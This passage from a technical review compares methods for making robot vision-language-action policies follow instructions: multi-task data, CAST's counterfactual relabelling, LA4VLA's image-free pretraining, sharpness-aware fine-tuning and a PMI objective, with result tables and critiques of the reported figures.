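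More variety does not always help. In a simulated test, the same researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero on new combinations because the model could again tell the task from the angle.

*LangGap* gives a less encouraging picture of adding tasks to existing scenes. Its experiments fine-tuned π0.5 on some of the benchmark's new tasks:

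- With one new task, success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%.
- With five new tasks and one original, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%.
- With the same five new tasks and all 40 original ones, it reached only 4%.

The last of these policies scored 22.8% on the full set of 59 new tasks, compared with 21.4% for the original π0.5. Its success rate on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5%. *LangGap* attributes the poor results to a fundamental limitation of current VLAs.

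That conclusion seems too strong. The 28% and 4% are success rates on tasks that were in the training data, and ordinary behaviour cloning does well on the ten tasks that share LIBERO-Goal's scene. The set-up, which used low-rank adaptation and a batch size of eight, may be a larger part of the problem. Both multi-task runs lasted 200,000 steps, and the five new tasks probably made up about five-sixths of the examples in the smaller run and a ninth in the larger one, so they may have received too little training.

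### Writing new tasks for old recordings

Recording more tasks takes operators' time, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate the alternatives from existing recordings. Their main application is a wheeled robot that follows instructions such as "move along the white wall". The method works as follows:

1. Divide each recorded drive into segments such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on changes in the robot's heading. Train a small policy to carry out these simple commands.
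2. Have a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe what the robot did, and remove descriptions that conflict with its movements.
3. At the boundaries between segments, ask the model for another instruction the robot could have followed from that image, along with a matching simple command. Where the robot turned right into a hallway, the model might suggest going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".
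4. Let the small policy generate eight steps of movement for that command. Add the image, the new instruction and the new movement to the training data.

A VLA then learns from the enlarged dataset by ordinary imitation. For navigation, the dataset has 16,000 recordings with 65,000 descriptions and 86,000 generated movements.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with the same quantity that motivates LangForce. If ℓᵃ is the simple command, which one can work out from the movement, then

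I(a;ℓ|v) ≥ H(ℓᵃ|v) − H(ℓᵃ|ℓ,v).

The mutual information between instruction and action, given the image, is the entropy of the action given the image minus its entropy given both the image and the instruction. Adding examples with different actions at the same image raises the first entropy, and pairing each instruction with a single action keeps the second low. If an image has four equally common actions and each instruction determines the action, the mutual information is log 4 = 1.386 nats, compared with zero if the image has only one action. Unlike LangForce, CAST changes the data, so it raises the ceiling on this mutual information.

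The comparison is an otherwise identical VLA trained on the descriptions of what the robot actually did. The table shows the total results across the individual tasks on real robots. "Distractors" are other objects that the robot could plausibly handle.

| Test | Without counterfactual data | With counterfactual data |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to an object | 7/45 | 24/45 |
| Keep moving alongside or between things | 2/45 | 27/45 |
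| Move to a place relative to something | 14/45 | 17/45 |
| Manipulation, no distractors | 32/60 | 35/60 |
| Manipulation, with distractors | 19/60 | 32/60 |

Navigation success rose from 17% to 50% overall. The paper reports the gain as 27%, which doesn't match its task results. It also lists 35 successes for manipulation with distractors, but the six tasks add up to 32. Even with 32, the gap is 22 percentage points, or about two and a half standard errors.

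The manipulation results are what one would expect if the new data made the policy rely more on language. Without distractors, the robot can infer the task from the image, and the two policies did about equally well. With distractors, the ordinary policy had 13 fewer successes, while the policy trained on the new data had only three fewer. The ordinary policy put a mushroom on a plate in eight of ten trials but never succeeded in putting it in a pot or on a cloth. If the plate, pot and cloth were all in view, the policy seems to have chosen where to put the mushroom from the scene instead of the instruction.

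Two other navigation results help show where the gain came from. When a vision-language model chose simple commands while the robot was driving, the robot succeeded in only 26 of 135 trials, so the model's knowledge was much more useful as training data. A network trained on the CAST data without a pretrained vision-language backbone succeeded in 44 trials, nearly twice as many as the 23 for the ordinary VLA, which had a stronger backbone.

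### Generated labels can be wrong

Kondoh and colleagues object that this approach requires costly relabelling with large models and inherits those models' weak spatial and physical reasoning. (Their own method, CounterAlign, swaps instructions that are already in the dataset.)

The CAST evaluation partly supports them. Eleven people judged 440 navigation labels and found about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the counterfactual labels correct. Most errors were in how the movement related to the scene, and some of the generated movements would probably have caused a collision. Mutual information cannot detect errors of this kind when they are consistent, as in the example of the robot that swaps the cup and the bowl.

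Still, navigation success nearly tripled with these labels. Random errors may largely average out, but a systematic error, such as regularly confusing two directions, would teach the policy the wrong behaviour.

The objection is more serious for manipulation, where a small error can ruin a grasp. The judges did not assess any of the 500,000 generated manipulation examples. Glossop and colleagues produced the movements with an existing policy that already followed commands such as "pick up the corn", so the new policy may partly have inherited that skill. CAST also generates no images of what happens after the robot departs from the recording, so the policy can learn how to begin an alternative task but has to complete the task using what it learned from other recordings.

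### Pretraining without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, change what the policy sees during an early stage of training. They first trained a small VLA on short movements and tested it on 100 cases with a specified direction. The arm went the right way in 98% of cases with the matching image, 63% with no image, and only 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, so the image could override the instruction.

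To strengthen the connection between words and movements, they divided 9,560 demonstrations from DROID, a large real-robot dataset, into short segments. A vision-language model proposed 56,899 segments with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target", and human checkers kept 33,116. The policy then learned to predict each movement from the instruction and the robot's position, without images. Afterwards it trained on the target tasks in the usual way, with images.

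Without images, the instruction can lower the imitation loss more, because the arm's position alone often doesn't determine the next movement. To separate this effect from that of the extra training, Lin and colleagues pretrained another policy on the same segments with their images. The table shows success rates in percent. MetaWorld is another simulated manipulation benchmark.

| Pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real arm |
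|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| Segments with images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Segments without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Both, mixed together | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

In the real-arm tests, the robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three shelf positions, or put a drink in one of nine grid cells. These tests are the most relevant to language because the starting scene within each task was the same for every target, so only the instruction showed which target was meant. Pretraining without images beat pretraining with them by 33 points, about four standard errors.

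All these policies learned the final tasks from 100 demonstrations per task in ambiguous scenes. The low score without pretraining suggests that ambiguous data may not be enough when there are few demonstrations and the model is small. But the scores don't distinguish choosing the wrong target from missing the right one.

Lin and colleagues also found that the pretrained policy moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases when given no images. They ran this test before the final training stage, so it doesn't show whether the finished policy still follows directions when the image suggests otherwise. They also didn't test requests that were feasible in a scene but that nobody had demonstrated there. Learning to act from words alone could even strengthen the instruction shortcut, although the segment instructions mostly describe movements rather than particular objects or places.

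APT applies the opposite restriction, training first on images without instructions, and also improves on ordinary training. Some of the benefit in both cases may therefore come from learning to produce sensible movements first.

### Keeping the loss flat during fine-tuning

The pretrained model behind a VLA may already connect words with objects, and fine-tuning on a small robot dataset can damage that connection. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a Conference on Robot Learning paper, try to prevent this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). The method looks for network weights, θ, where the loss L stays low even if the weights change slightly. Each training step has three parts:

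1. Compute the gradient g of the ordinary imitation loss.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient.

Zhang and Bisk fine-tuned π0.5 on the usual 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on requests that nobody had demonstrated in those scenes. The table gives success rates in percent. The first row is derived from the gains they report, which correspond to the version in the last row.

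| Fine-tuning | LIBERO-PRO, changed tasks | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 27 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 35.6 | 33.2 | 48.5 |
| Lower learning rate and SAM | 42.2 | 35.5 | 51.4 |
| The same, with averaged weights | 43.6 | 38.2 | 53.3 |

Every version used the same demonstrations, so a policy can become much better at following new requests without new data or an information term. Most of the gain on LangGap and LIBERO-CF, and about half on LIBERO-PRO, came from lowering the learning rate. SAM added 2.3 to 6.6 points.

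The flatness measurements don't fully support the explanation either. Zhang and Bisk report a sharpness of 0.016 for the ordinary policy and 0.022 for the one with the lower learning rate, which followed instructions better. If these figures are comparable, flatness is only part of the explanation, and smaller changes to the pretrained weights may matter more.

On a real arm, Zhang and Bisk collected 50 demonstrations of one task in each of five scenes, then asked the fine-tuned policies for a different object. Average success was 13.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 36.3% with SAM. Some of the gain came from better grasping, since the ordinary policy sometimes reached the right object but failed to pick it up.

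SAM also did better on all three simulated benchmarks than the policy trained on LangGap's additional tasks. This is weak evidence that a better optimiser helps more than better data, because the LangGap policy used low-rank adaptation, which lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks by 8.1 points in Zhang and Bisk's tests.

### How these remedies compare with a PMI term

| Remedy | New robot recordings | Main extra cost | Problem it addresses |
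|---|---|---|---|
| PMI term, as in LangForce | no | second pass through the backbone in training | scene shortcut |
| Several tasks per scene | yes | operators' time | scene shortcut |
| CAST | no | queries to a large model, and a policy for simple commands | scene shortcut |
| LA4VLA | no | human checks of about 57,000 segments | weak connection between words and movements |
| SAM | no | about twice the computation in fine-tuning | loss of pretrained knowledge |

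LangForce is among the options that need less computation. Lian and colleagues say that its two passes can share the processing of the image, so training takes only marginally longer. SAM needs more computation, but the evidence that it helps with undemonstrated requests is better. None of these remedies is aimed at the instruction shortcut. Correcting it requires recordings in which the same instruction calls for different movements, as in the Equivariant Counterfactual Training of Chen and colleagues.

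Lian and colleagues themselves regard ambiguous data as the fundamental solution, and LangForce as a way to use existing datasets that would be expensive to record or annotate again. But if those datasets have only one task per scene, an exact PMI term gives the policy no more information than behaviour cloning does.

They also argue that an explicit objective remains useful with broader data, because training can still exploit links between particular scenes and tasks. This argument is more promising. When a scene has 20 recordings of one task and one of another, imitation already rewards the policy for using language, but the policy may be slow to learn to do so, and an extra term in the objective could help.

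Testing this would require training the same model on single-task data and on ambiguous data, each with and without the PMI term, using the same number of recordings. No published study appears to have done so, and *LangGap* lists combining the two approaches as future work. Lian and colleagues ran the ambiguous-data half of this experiment in their vegetable task, where people demonstrated all four targets in the same scene. LangForce clearly outperformed plain behaviour cloning there, which suggests that the method may help when the data is ambiguous, though better grasping could also explain the lead.

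The KAIST study did test all four combinations of model and data for a different change to the data, which used sentences describing each segment's movement. These sentences made both models follow directions far better, while LangForce's loss gave no advantage.
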